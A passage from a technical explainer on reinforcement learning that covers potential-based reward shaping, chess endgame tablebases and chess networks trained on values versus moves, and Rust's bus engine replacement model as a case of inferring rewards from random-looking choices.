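Jenner and colleagues also give a rule for choosing one reward to represent all those that differ only by shaping. It amounts to choosing the reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares. The rule is useful for measuring how much two rewards differ apart from shaping, since all three rewards in the table would have the same representative. It does not find the true values, because the level it sets is a convention, like measuring altitude from sea level.

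### Scaling, constants and endings

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it multiplies the values, advantages and gaps by that number. As Adamczyk and colleagues note, this invariance holds only when the agent maximises the return alone, without regularisation (an added term such as a bonus for randomness). If rewards grow tenfold while the bonus stays the same, the agent will act less randomly.

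In a process that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every value and changes nothing else. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this is a case of shaping, with the constant potential $c/(\gamma-1)$. When the process can end, however, an agent collects the constant more often by staying longer. In the corridor, leaving s3 then yields $1+c$, while staying there forever yields $10c$. Staying is better once $c$ exceeds 1/9, and the threshold is the same in s1 and s2. The agent therefore still walks to the end when $c$ is 0.1, but never leaves when $c$ is 0.2.

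Two of Müller and Kudenko's standard test tasks differ in this way. In Cart Pole the agent gets 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, and in Mountain Car it loses 1 for each step until it drives up a hill. Subtracting 2 from every reward in Cart Pole would make it best to drop the pole as soon as possible.

The potential must be 0 where the process ends for the same reason. Suppose Φ is 0 in all three states of the corridor and −2 at the end. The move out of s3 then yields 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so it becomes optimal to stay forever and collect 0. In Klassen's row of positions, the goal had a potential of 9, but this did not change the optimal actions because, without discounting, every route to that one goal collects the same extra 9.

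Müller and Kudenko hold that the potential must also be 0 when a time limit cuts a training episode short. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates the term left over if it isn't. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, this term is at most $0.99^{324}$, or about 4%, of the largest potential. This is negligible only if it is small compared with the action gaps, which can themselves be small.

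The shaping term must also use the agent's own discount rate. Suppose a designer gives the corridor potentials of 1, 2 and 3 but omits the discount, adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the agent discounts at 0.9. Leaving s3 yields 1 − 3 = −2 and staying yields 0, so the agent stays. With the correct formula, each Stay in s3 would have a shaping reward of −0.3, and leaving would be better by the usual 0.1. In effect, the mistake adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) for every arrival in a state, which rewards the agent most for staying where the potential is high.

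An observer who assumes the wrong discount rate will regard some rewards as equivalent even though they lead to different behaviour. This is a practical risk in studies of people. Skalse and Abate note that inverse reinforcement learning mostly assumes exponential discounting, in which each extra step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor, whereas behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and then flattens, describes humans better.

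### Two learners that act alike and store different values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that an observer may learn no more from watching an agent during learning than from seeing its finished policy, even though a learner's mistakes depend on what it currently expects.

He compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives only the original rewards, but its initial action values are higher than the first agent's by Φ(s) in each state s. After each step, Q-learning moves the stored value of the chosen action partway towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the highest stored value in the next state. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first agent's reward. The same terms appear in the second agent's correction because its stored values are higher by Φ(s′) in the next state, and the value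 subtracted from the target is higher by Φ(s). If the agents have the same experiences, they therefore make the same corrections.

In the corridor with Φ = $V^*$, suppose the first agent starts at zero everywhere and each update moves a stored value halfway to its target. Both agents first go right from s3. The first has a stored value of 0 and receives 1 − 1 = 0, while the second has a stored value of 1 and receives 1, so neither value changes. On another visit, both try Stay. The first receives −0.1 and lowers its stored value from 0 to −0.05. The second receives 0 and remains in a state worth 1, so its target is 0.9 and it lowers its stored value from 1 to 0.95. Both now rate Stay 0.05 below Right, and their stored values in s3 still differ by exactly 1.

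Identical corrections lead to identical behaviour if each agent's choice depends only on the differences between the stored values in a state. Wiewiora calls such policies advantage-based. They include the greedy policy, one that is greedy except for an occasional random action, and the common rule that makes higher-valued actions exponentially more likely. A policy of searching until the agent finds an option worth more than 10 would not qualify, because it depends on the absolute size of the values.

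*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because the two agents must learn from the same sequence of samples. For agents that store a table of values, the requirement is milder than it sounds. Their first choices have the same probabilities, so given the same random draws they have the same first experience and make the same correction, and the argument then repeats for each later step. No statistical test on their behaviour during training can therefore distinguish them. Yet one ends up storing $Q^*$ and the other $Q^*-\Phi$, each correct for the rewards that agent received.

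The equivalence between shaping and choosing starting values fails for some learners. Müller and Kudenko report that it does not hold when the potential changes during training, although the optimal policy stays the same. Wiewiora proves it only for tables, where updating one entry does not change the others. For large or continuous state spaces, he expects that shaping may still offer something that choosing starting values does not.

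### Where the level matters

Φ can differ greatly from the true values without changing which actions are optimal, but it can greatly affect how long the agent takes to learn them. Wiewiora cites earlier results on goal-reaching tasks. If the starting values are too low, an agent may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. In deterministic environments, optimistic starting values reduce this to polynomial time.

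Müller and Kudenko tested how sensitive learning is to the level, using a 25-by-25 grid with Φ = $V^*$, supposedly the best potential. Agents whose stored values all started at 1, or all at −1, had not converged after 100,000 steps. Optimal actions have a shaped value of 0, so an agent that starts at 1 rates every untried action above the optimal one. An agent that starts at −1 tends to repeat whichever bad action it tried first. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took much longer to settle, because untried actions had the same value as optimal ones. Müller and Kudenko report that starting at 0.01 solved this, but their explanation, that the agent should be slightly pessimistic about optimal actions, seems to require a starting value just below 0.

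By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agents that failed were equivalent to unshaped agents that started with every state's optimal value shifted by the same amount, either +1 or −1. This uniform error is harmless at first, but learning corrects one action at a time, so the error soon becomes uneven and begins to affect the agent's choices.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the end states. They choose the constant to match the starting values and the usual reward per step. On a grid with γ = 0.95 and a reward only at the goal, they tried three starting values and several constants, and only the matching constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. With a penalty of 1 per step and starting values of 0, the matching constant is 1/(0.95 − 1) = −20. The agent then receives a shaping reward of nearly 20 when an episode ends, even if it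 ends because time ran out. In some runs the agent learned very fast, but in others it kept returning to the place where time had run out before and never learned the task.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes a similar trap in a navigation task with lava. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance of about 8.5. Halfway to the goal, the best possible step forward earns a shaping reward of 0.12. Stepping into the lava there earns 0.5, because it ends the episode and the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0. Dying and reaching the goal both give a discounted shaping total of exactly 1, as the theorem requires, so only the task reward distinguishes them. An agent that has not yet found the task reward has good reason, given its evidence so far, to prefer the lava.

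Adamczyk and colleagues let the learner supply its own potential, namely its current estimate of the state's value multiplied by a fixed number η. The potential changes at every update, so Wiewiora's equivalence does not apply, but for a limited range of η they prove that the stored action values converge to

$$Q^*(s,a)-\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\,V^*(s)$$

where $Q^*$ and $V^*$ belong to the original reward. The highest stored value in each state is then $V^*(s)/(1+\eta)$. With η = −0.5, which is within the range, an agent in the corridor would end up storing values of 1.62, 1.8 and 2 for the three states. These are exactly double the true ones, while the gaps between its actions would still be 0.081, 0.09 and 0.1. Someone who read the agent's memory and took the numbers for expected returns under the original reward would be wrong by a factor of two in every state, and the agent would walk to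 the end all the same.

They also tried the method with neural networks on 40 Atari video games and found that it sped up training, with η of about 2 working best overall. However, for each game they compared the unshaped learner with the best of six settings of η, which biases the comparison in the method's favor. The convergence proof also covers positive η only up to $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, about 0.05 when γ is 0.9, so it does not cover the settings that did well. If the formula still held at η = 2, the trained network would store a third of the true value of every state.

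## Chess endgames: recovering values from perfect play when the rules are known

The rules of chess fix where each move leads and what counts as a win, so an observer can't fit any values they like to the optimal policy by choosing a suitable reward, as they could in the corridor. An optimal policy for both players therefore determines the value of every position. Endgames with few pieces are a useful example because computers have solved them, and anyone can look up the best moves and exact results.

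### What a tablebase stores

An endgame tablebase is a database of results for every position with a given set of pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides. Programs build it backwards, listing every checkmate, then every position where a player can give mate in one move, then every position where all the opponent's moves allow that, and so on. The positions left when this process stops are draws.

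Complete tables cover up to seven pieces, counting the kings. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess site Lichess, describes a partial eight-piece table that went online in 2025. The table takes up 63 TiB and covers only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that players reach in practice.

Besides the result, a table usually gives the distance to a win, which Lichess defines in three ways. Depth to mate is the number of moves to checkmate. Depth to conversion is the number of moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win, whichever comes first. Depth to zeroing is the number of moves to any capture or pawn move that keeps the win. Captures and pawn moves reset the count for the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without either. A player who keeps reducing any one of these distances will eventually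 give mate, because captures and pawn moves run out, but only reducing depth to zeroing reliably avoids a draw under the fifty-move rule.

The measures can rank winning moves differently. Suppose White can capture a rook now and mate on move three, or ignore the rook and mate on move two. Capturing the rook gives the smaller depth to conversion, but ignoring it gives the smaller depth to mate.

The table contains only values, not moves. To choose a move, a program looks up the position each legal move leads to and picks the move with the best value. This works because the program knows the scoring as well as $V^*$ and the dynamics, which, as we saw earlier, don't determine the optimal action on their own.

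### What the best move leaves out

Chess players name squares by a letter for the column and a number for the row. Suppose White's king is on a1, Black's king is on e7, and an unprotected black queen gives check from b2. White's only legal move is to take the queen. If there are no other pieces, the game is then a draw. Adding a white rook on h5 makes the position a win for White, and adding a black rook on h8 instead makes it a loss. The optimal move is the same in all three positions, so we can't infer the result from it.

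A list of all the optimal moves in a position may not determine its value either. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, with no discounting, every legal move in a lost position has a value of −1, because each leads to a position that the opponent wins. Every legal move is therefore optimal. With two bare kings every legal move is also optimal, but the value is 0 because they all draw.

Knowing that a move is the only good one doesn't determine whether the position is won or drawn. Lichess reports that, according to the endgame tablebase, moving the bishop to h1 was Black's only way to draw in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. In another position, the only good move might be the only way to win.

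### Playing the policy out

Someone who knows the rules can find the value of a position by letting the policy choose the moves for both sides until the game ends. If the policy always makes the same move in the same position, one game is enough. Both sides have to play optimally. If only White does, the result is only an upper limit on what White could get against perfect defence, since a weak opponent may lose a drawn position.

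Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, Black has a king on c8, and it is White's move. The fastest win is to move the king to c6. Black's king can then go only to b8, where the queen mates it from b7, or to d8, where the queen mates it from d7.

This calculation is called policy evaluation. The linear equations that remain once the policy is fixed give the same answer. With $P$ for the policy's transition probabilities and $r$ for its expected immediate rewards, their solution is

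$$V=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}r$$

In the example, the policy passes through three positions: White to move, Black to move, and White about to give mate. We count rewards from White's point of view, with 1 for the mating move, and discount by 0.9 after each move by either player. The equation becomes

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.81\\0&1&0.9\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.81\\0.9\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

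These are the values of the original corridor, because the game is now three steps in a line with a reward of 1 at the end. If Black chose between b8 and d8 by tossing a coin, $P$ would contain two probabilities of ½, and the same formula would average over both moves.

The policy also gives the values of moves it never chooses. To find the value of such a move, we play it and then follow the policy. If White's queen moves to d7, for example, Black's king takes it and the game is a draw, so the action value is 0, which is 0.81 less than the best move's. Playing one such game for each legal move gives all the action values in the position.

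The policy and the rules together determine the value, but finding it may take a lot of computation. The longest known forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves by White, so finding its length from the policy means playing out 1,097 moves, counting both sides. A depth-to-mate table gives the length in one lookup.

Tablebases similarly save space by leaving some values to be computed when needed. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases*, the widely used Syzygy tables store depth to zeroing for only one side to move, and a program can work out the missing values by trying each move. The eight-piece table uses the same marker for draws and losses, so Lichess tells them apart by looking up the same position with the colours reversed. If the opponent would win from there, the original position is a loss.

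Chess as a whole is the extreme case. The rules determine whether the starting position is a win or a draw, but calculating which is far beyond any computer. If we had a policy that we knew to be perfect, we could find out by having it play one game against itself.

### Scoring and endless shuffling

In the queen ending above, White has 29 legal moves. Three put the queen on b7, c7 or d7, where Black's king can take it. The other 26 keep the win, so under undiscounted win-draw-loss scoring they all tie for best.

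A policy that chooses freely among those 26 moves may never win, because White can move the queen back and forth forever while keeping a winning position. If play repeats a cycle of positions with no rewards and no discounting, the policy evaluation equations also fail to determine the values. They require only that all the positions in the cycle have the same value, which could be any number, so the matrix $I-P$ has no inverse.

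In actual chess the fifty-move rule stops the shuffling, and a player can also claim a draw when the same position occurs three times. A policy that shuffles until the game is drawn gets 0 instead of 1, so it isn't optimal. But the state must now include some history. Besides the pieces, it needs whose turn it is, the rights to castle and to capture en passant, and information about repetitions and the fifty-move count (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026, *Chessformer*). Even with these rules, White can shuffle for about forty moves and still win, because a queen and king can force mate in at most ten.

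For the same reason, an engine needs more than whether a position is won, drawn or lost. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* explains that an engine uses the win-draw-loss files to decide which endgames to aim for, but needs the distance files to finish complicated ones reliably.

Discounting breaks the tie and makes moving the king to c6 White's only optimal move. If mate comes on the $n$th move from now, counting both players' moves, the position is worth $\gamma^{n-1}$ to the winner. The value then depends only on the distance to mate, so anyone who knows $\gamma$ can convert one into the other. The value is negative for the losing side, so the best defence is the one that delays mate longest. All drawing moves are still tied at 0, and Black's king moves to b8 and d8 are still tied because both allow mate on the next move.

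With perfect play, discounting never makes a player prefer a draw to a win. Even with a mate 549 moves away and γ = 0.99, the win has a value of about 0.000016, which is more than the draw's value of 0. If players can make mistakes, discounting can favor a risky quick win over a certain slow one. With γ = 0.9, a 60% chance of mating at once and otherwise drawing is worth 0.6, while a certain mate on the 21st move is worth 0.12.

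### Networks trained on moves and on values

Outside solved endgames, programs have to estimate values. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well neural networks could play without searching through future moves. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning in each position and after each legal move.

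Ruoss and colleagues trained one network to predict action values, another to predict state values, and a third to predict Stockfish's best move. The action-value network plays by evaluating every legal move. The state-value network needs the rules to generate the next positions, and it chooses the one that is worst for the opponent. The imitation network picks the move it rates most probable. When Stockfish rated several moves as equally good, they arbitrarily labelled one of them as best.

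The table shows their results for small networks with 9 million parameters. Elo is a rating scale for playing strength, on which a player with a 200-point lead is expected to score about 76% of the available points. Both Elo columns give the lead over the imitation network.

| Trained on | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's move | Rank correlation of moves | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
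|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 | +257 | +264 |
| Best moves | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 | 0 | 0 |

Each position has one state value but about thirty action values, so the action-value network had far more training data from the same games. When all three networks trained on 40 million examples, the action-value network no longer outperformed the state-value network. The imitation network was still about 250 points behind.

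Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the imitation network plays worse because its training data record only the best move. Consistent with this, it chose Stockfish's move almost as often as the state-value network did, but its ranking of all the moves correlated much less with Stockfish's. They expect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but they didn't test this. A perfect imitator would play exactly as well as Stockfish, so the missing scores matter only because the network makes mistakes. When it misses the best move, it has learned little about which other moves are nearly as good.

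The largest network from Ruoss and colleagues, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) notes that this network was trained on values, although Ruoss and colleagues also tested a policy.

The model trained by Ruoss and colleagues had trouble finishing won games. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it gives the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded every such mate as a 100% chance of winning. They also divided the scale from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins. By their conversion formula, the top bin starts at an advantage of about thirteen pawns, so a position with that advantage gets the same label as mate in one.

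In a game against a human, their smallest network could have forced mate in three with a knight check on h6, but it played a different knight check that left it with mate in five. That still wins, but the network stores no plan between moves, so its next move may follow a different one. Sometimes it drew or lost a game it had been winning, because the chance of a mistake adds up over a long game. To address this, they had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever the network predicted a winning chance above 99% for all five and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed it. The network's ratings therefore include some help from Stockfish in positions that were already won. The difficulty in finishing won games may also explain part of the difference between the network's ratings against humans and against programs, since humans tend to resign in hopeless positions and programs don't.

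The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by playing itself, dealt with slow wins by having it also predict how many moves are left in the game. Haque (2021) describes this prediction as an extra output next to the one that predicts the chances of a win, draw or loss. In a thread on the project's mailing list, *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), one contributor writes that the endgame results were already good but "the games are just ugly", and explains that the extra output steers the engine towards quicker results.

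### Later networks that play without search

Leela's networks have separate outputs for moves and values. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which the network finds the only drawing move, king to g7, and separately evaluates the position as a draw, which the move alone would not have shown.

Monroe and colleagues compared two ways of choosing moves with a newer Leela network. Choosing the most probable move gave a rating of 2374, while Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2299 in the same tournament. Evaluating the position after every legal move and choosing the best gave 2466, but took about twenty times as much computing. If the network's move probabilities and position evaluations were both exact, the two methods would choose equally good moves, so at least one of these outputs must contain errors.

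Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to improve the same network's choice of moves through self-play, rewarding only the result. They found that the network's prediction of the result could be much more confident than its choice of move. In one eight-piece endgame, a rook move to h6 was the only one of 24 legal moves that gave checkmate. The network gave this move a probability of 68.7% and gave 26.6% to a rook check that was not mate. An agent choosing moves with these probabilities would miss the mate 31.3% of the time.

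The solution was to make the choice of moves less random as the predicted result becomes more certain. In this position, that raised the probability of the mate to almost 100%. The method doesn't measure the distance to mate, so it works only if the most probable move is a good one, which is less often true with longer mates. The original network solved 99.9% of puzzles with mate in one but only 58.0% with mate in five, although a forced mate has the same win-draw-loss value at any distance. When it failed, the correct move was its second choice 71% of the time, so the probabilities contained useful information beyond the top choice.

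Labels such as "grandmaster" are a poor guide to how strong these policies are. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies the label to the network's move output alone, and reports a 5–0 result against a human rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the label because nobody has tested such networks in games at classical time limits, and ratings from fast online games run well above those from ordinary tournaments.

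Puzzle scores can also be a misleading measure of playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of the network on puzzles alone, which raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8%. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. A policy's value depends on its moves in all the positions it reaches, and most of those positions are unlike puzzles.

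## Bus engine replacement: what random-looking choices reveal about value differences

In chess, the rules supply the reward, and a tablebase gives the same answer every time. Researchers who study people usually have to infer the reward, and a person's choices vary from month to month even when the situation looks the same. Because of this variation, how often someone picks one option over another can show how far apart the two are in value, which perfectly consistent choices never show.

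The standard example is Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, he decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used these decisions to estimate the costs Zurcher seemed to have in mind, including the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down, which is hard to observe directly.

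### Ten years of decisions

Zurcher gave Rust monthly odometer readings and repair diaries for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. The records include 124 engine replacements, at an average of about 216,000 miles. Rust based his estimates on the 104 newest buses, which had 60 replacements in 8,156 monthly observations. Zurcher replaced engines 57,600 miles earlier on average in the buses bought from 1979 onwards than in those from 1975, even though each replacement cost more ($9,499 compared with $7,513).

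In the simplest model, the state is the mileage since the last replacement, and running costs rise with mileage. The optimal policy is then to replace the engine once it reaches a threshold mileage. But Zurcher replaced one engine at 82,400 miles and another at 387,300, and no single threshold fits both. Rust also points out that a threshold is one number, so it could have determined at most one parameter of the cost function.

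Rust assumes that Zurcher knew things the records leave out. A component might have failed, or a driver might have reported that the bus was running well. The service bays might all have been full, or there might have been rebuilt engines to spare. A statistician might instead add a random error to each decision, but Rust rejects this as inconsistent, because it means assuming in the model that Zurcher acts optimally and in the statistics that he randomly doesn't.

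### Hidden payoffs or a taste for randomness

Rust represents this private knowledge by an extra payoff ε(a), called a shock, for each action in each month. Zurcher sees the shocks and picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. The shocks are independent draws from an extreme-value (or Gumbel) distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance that a shock is below $x$ is

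$$\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-m)/\alpha}\big)$$

where α sets the spread and $m$ is chosen to make the mean zero.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the choice probabilities from this formula. Adding $Q(s,a)$ to a shock multiplies the inner exponential by $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. To get the chance that every action's total is below $x$, we multiply the separate chances, so the inner exponentials add up:

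$$\exp\!\Big(-e^{-(x-m)/\alpha}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\Big)$$

The chance that one particular action wins with a total close to $x$ is the density of its own total there, times the chance that the other totals are lower. Taking the density brings down a factor of $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, and the rest of the product is the same for every action. Each action's probability is therefore proportional to that factor:

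$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}},\qquad V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}$$

The second formula, with a natural logarithm, is the average of the winning total. It holds because the winning total has the same distribution as a single shock shifted up by that amount. $Q(s,a)$ is still the reward plus γ times the average $V$ of the next state, but $V$ is now a soft value, which includes the shocks the agent expects to benefit from. The soft-optimal policy becomes the ordinary optimal policy as α shrinks to 0, and gets closer to random choice as α grows.

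Machine learning researchers usually reach the same formulas without hidden payoffs. Their agent receives a bonus of α times the entropy of its policy, $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. At the best probabilities, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so $Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ must be the same for every action. This again makes the probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. The average of $Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over actions is the expected action value plus the bonus, which is $V(s)$, so the expression equals $V(s)$ for every action.

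Kang proves that the two accounts give the same action values, policy and distribution of recorded behaviour, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. But on the first account Zurcher always takes the best action given what he knows, while on the second he likes being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They cite Matejka and McKay, who derived the same choice probabilities for a one-off decision in which information about the options is costly.

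### Log-odds as value differences

Both accounts imply that $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, so the logarithm of an action's probability is its soft advantage in units of α. Subtracting this equation for one action from the same equation for another removes $V(s)$:

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)$$

If Zurcher keeps an engine 95% of the time at some mileage, the odds of keeping it are 19 to 1, so keeping it is worth log 19 ≈ 2.94 units of α more than replacing it. An ordinary optimal policy would show only that keeping it is better.

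The formula doesn't compare one state with another, because $V(s)$ has dropped out, and it gives differences only in units of α. Doubling every reward and α together leaves the policy unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot separate the scale of the rewards from α. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) follow the usual convention of setting α to 1 in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

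Rust had prices, so he could convert the units into dollars. He divided mileage into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles and used odometer readings to estimate how many intervals a bus moves up in a month. The 1975 buses stayed in the same interval 39% of the time, moved up one 60% of the time and moved up two or more about 1% of the time. He assumed that a replacement costs the same at any mileage and that monthly running costs rise linearly with mileage. This left two unknown numbers, the replacement cost and the rate at which running costs rise. For each trial pair, a computer solved for the soft values and calculated the probability of the recorded decisions. A search then adjusted the pair to maximize that probability. Each trial took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

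The estimated replacement cost was 11.73 units for the newer buses and 10.08 for the 1975 buses. Since the actual costs were $9,499 and $7,513, one unit is worth about $810 for the newer buses and $746 for the older ones. At these rates, the monthly running cost of a 1975 bus rises by $1.70 with every 5,000 miles. For the newer buses, Rust reports a rise of $3.75, although his printed estimates give about $3.91. Either figure is more than twice the $1.70 for the older buses, which would explain why Zurcher replaced the more expensive engines sooner.

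The log-odds can now be converted to dollars. In Rust's model of the 1975 buses, the chance of replacement in a given month levels off at about 7% near 450,000 miles. The odds of keeping the engine are 93 to 7, so keeping it is worth 2.59 units, or about $1,900, more than replacing it, before counting that month's shocks. Even at that mileage, Zurcher replaces an engine only when factors missing from the records favor replacement by more than that amount.

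There are few data at such mileages, and several cost functions fitted about equally well but implied very different behaviour there. Rust therefore showed Zurcher the curves and asked which best matched his own practice. Zurcher picked the ones that level off at 7 or 8%.

### The assumed discount rate

Rust compared two fixed values of the monthly discount rate γ, 0.9999 and 0, rather than estimating it. A value of 0 describes a manager who ignores the future. The far-sighted version fitted better, with a p-value of 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the 1975 ones. The evidence looks much stronger when the two groups are pooled, but another of Rust's tests rejects the assumption that they have the same costs. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved some discrepancies in the data processing and replicated Rust's twelve sets of estimates and six tests of short-sightedness.

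The results of these tests depend on the shape assumed for the cost function. For the newer buses, if costs rise linearly, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded decisions) is 2.36 higher at γ = 0.9999 than at γ = 0. The difference falls to 0.21 with a quadratic cost function and 0.11 with a cubic. With no restriction on the shape, it is exactly zero, because a short-sighted manager with suitable costs behaves just like a far-sighted one with different costs.

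Rust's better argument for a high discount factor is that γ = 0 implies absurd costs. With γ = 0, his estimates for the newer buses imply that monthly running costs rise by about $126 for every 5,000 miles, so a bus with 300,000 miles would cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine. With γ = 0.9999, the difference is about $235 a month. The second figure is clearly more plausible, but that judgment rests on outside knowledge about the costs, not on Zurcher's choices.

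### Every value function still fits

The same freedom exists for values, even when the observer knows γ, α, the dynamics and the exact probability of every action. The first theorem in Cao and colleagues concerns any policy that gives every action some probability. For any function $v$ of states, exactly one reward makes $v$ the soft value function and the policy soft-optimal:

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

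This is the formula from the corridor, except that the gap $g(s,a)$, which we could choose freely there, is now fixed at $-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$.

To prove it, we use the soft version of the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\alpha\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big]\Big)$$

Substituting the reward above and setting $V=v$ cancels the sums over next states, leaving $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$ in the square brackets. Dividing by $\alpha$ and taking the exponential gives $\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\alpha}$. The probabilities sum to one, so summing over actions gives $e^{v(s)/\alpha}$. The right-hand side is therefore $v(s)$, and $v$ solves the equation.

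It is also the only solution. The argument for the ordinary Bellman equation still works, because raising every square bracket by some amount raises the right-hand side by exactly that amount, as it does with a maximum. Cao and colleagues prove uniqueness differently, using Jensen's inequality. So $v$ is the soft value function, the square brackets are $Q(s,a)$, and the choice formula returns the policy we started with. No other reward gives both this policy and this $v$, because together they fix $Q(s,a)=v(s)+\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which determines the reward.

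Cao and colleagues explain the result by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards, but a policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one value per state. With Zurcher's 90 mileage intervals and two actions, there are 180 rewards, 90 observable frequencies and 90 values that the frequencies don't determine.

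Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion in terms of transformations. They prove (Theorem 3.3) that a soft-optimal policy with known α determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and changes that leave each action's average reward over next states the same.

Setting every soft value to zero ($v=0$) gives the simplest reward that fits, $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$. All states are then equally good, so the agent has no reason to think ahead. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator that fits the behaviour perfectly. But Cao and colleagues note that a common family of machine learning methods in effect makes this choice by taking the policy to be proportional to the exponential of the immediate reward. These methods therefore implicitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted.

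### A bus with two states

Suppose a bus is either New or Worn. Keeping the engine always leads to Worn, and replacing it always leads to New. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the manager keeps the engine with probability 0.95 when the bus is New and 0.6 when it is Worn. How much more is a New bus worth than a Worn one?

The answer needs an anchor, a reward we assume we know. Take one action $b$ in each state whose reward we know. Since $V(s)=Q(s,b)-\alpha\log\pi(b\mid s)$, we have

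$$V(s)=r(s,b)-\alpha\log\pi(b\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b)\,V(s')$$

This is one linear equation per state, with a single solution.

If replacing earns 0, the value of New is −log 0.05 + 0.9 times itself, which gives 2.996/0.1 = 29.96. The value of Worn is −log 0.4 + 0.9 × 29.96 = 27.88. New is worth 2.08 more than Worn.

If keeping earns 0, the value of Worn is −log 0.6 plus 0.9 times itself, which gives 5.11. The value of New is then −log 0.95 + 0.9 × 5.11 = 4.65, so New is now worth 0.46 less than Worn.

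| New, Worn | Replacing earns 0 | Keeping earns 0 | Reward is log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for keeping | 4.82, 2.28 | 0, 0 | −0.05, −0.51 |
| Reward for replacing | 0, 0 | −2.53, 0.01 | −3.00, −0.92 |
| Soft value | 29.96, 27.88 | 4.65, 5.11 | 0, 0 |
| New minus Worn | 2.08 | −0.46 | 0 |
| Probability of keeping | 0.95, 0.6 | 0.95, 0.6 | 0.95, 0.6 |

The two anchors give different reasons why the manager replaces a worn engine more often than a new one. In the first column, a worn bus earns less. In the second, a worn bus runs as well as a new one, but replacing its engine costs nothing, while replacing a new engine costs 2.53.

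The negative sign remains when the randomness bonus is excluded from the value. The policy and the dynamics fix the discounted bonus at 5.07 from New and 5.43 from Worn in every column. Without it, New is worth 2.44 more than Worn under the first anchor and 0.10 less under the second.

### Where anchors come from

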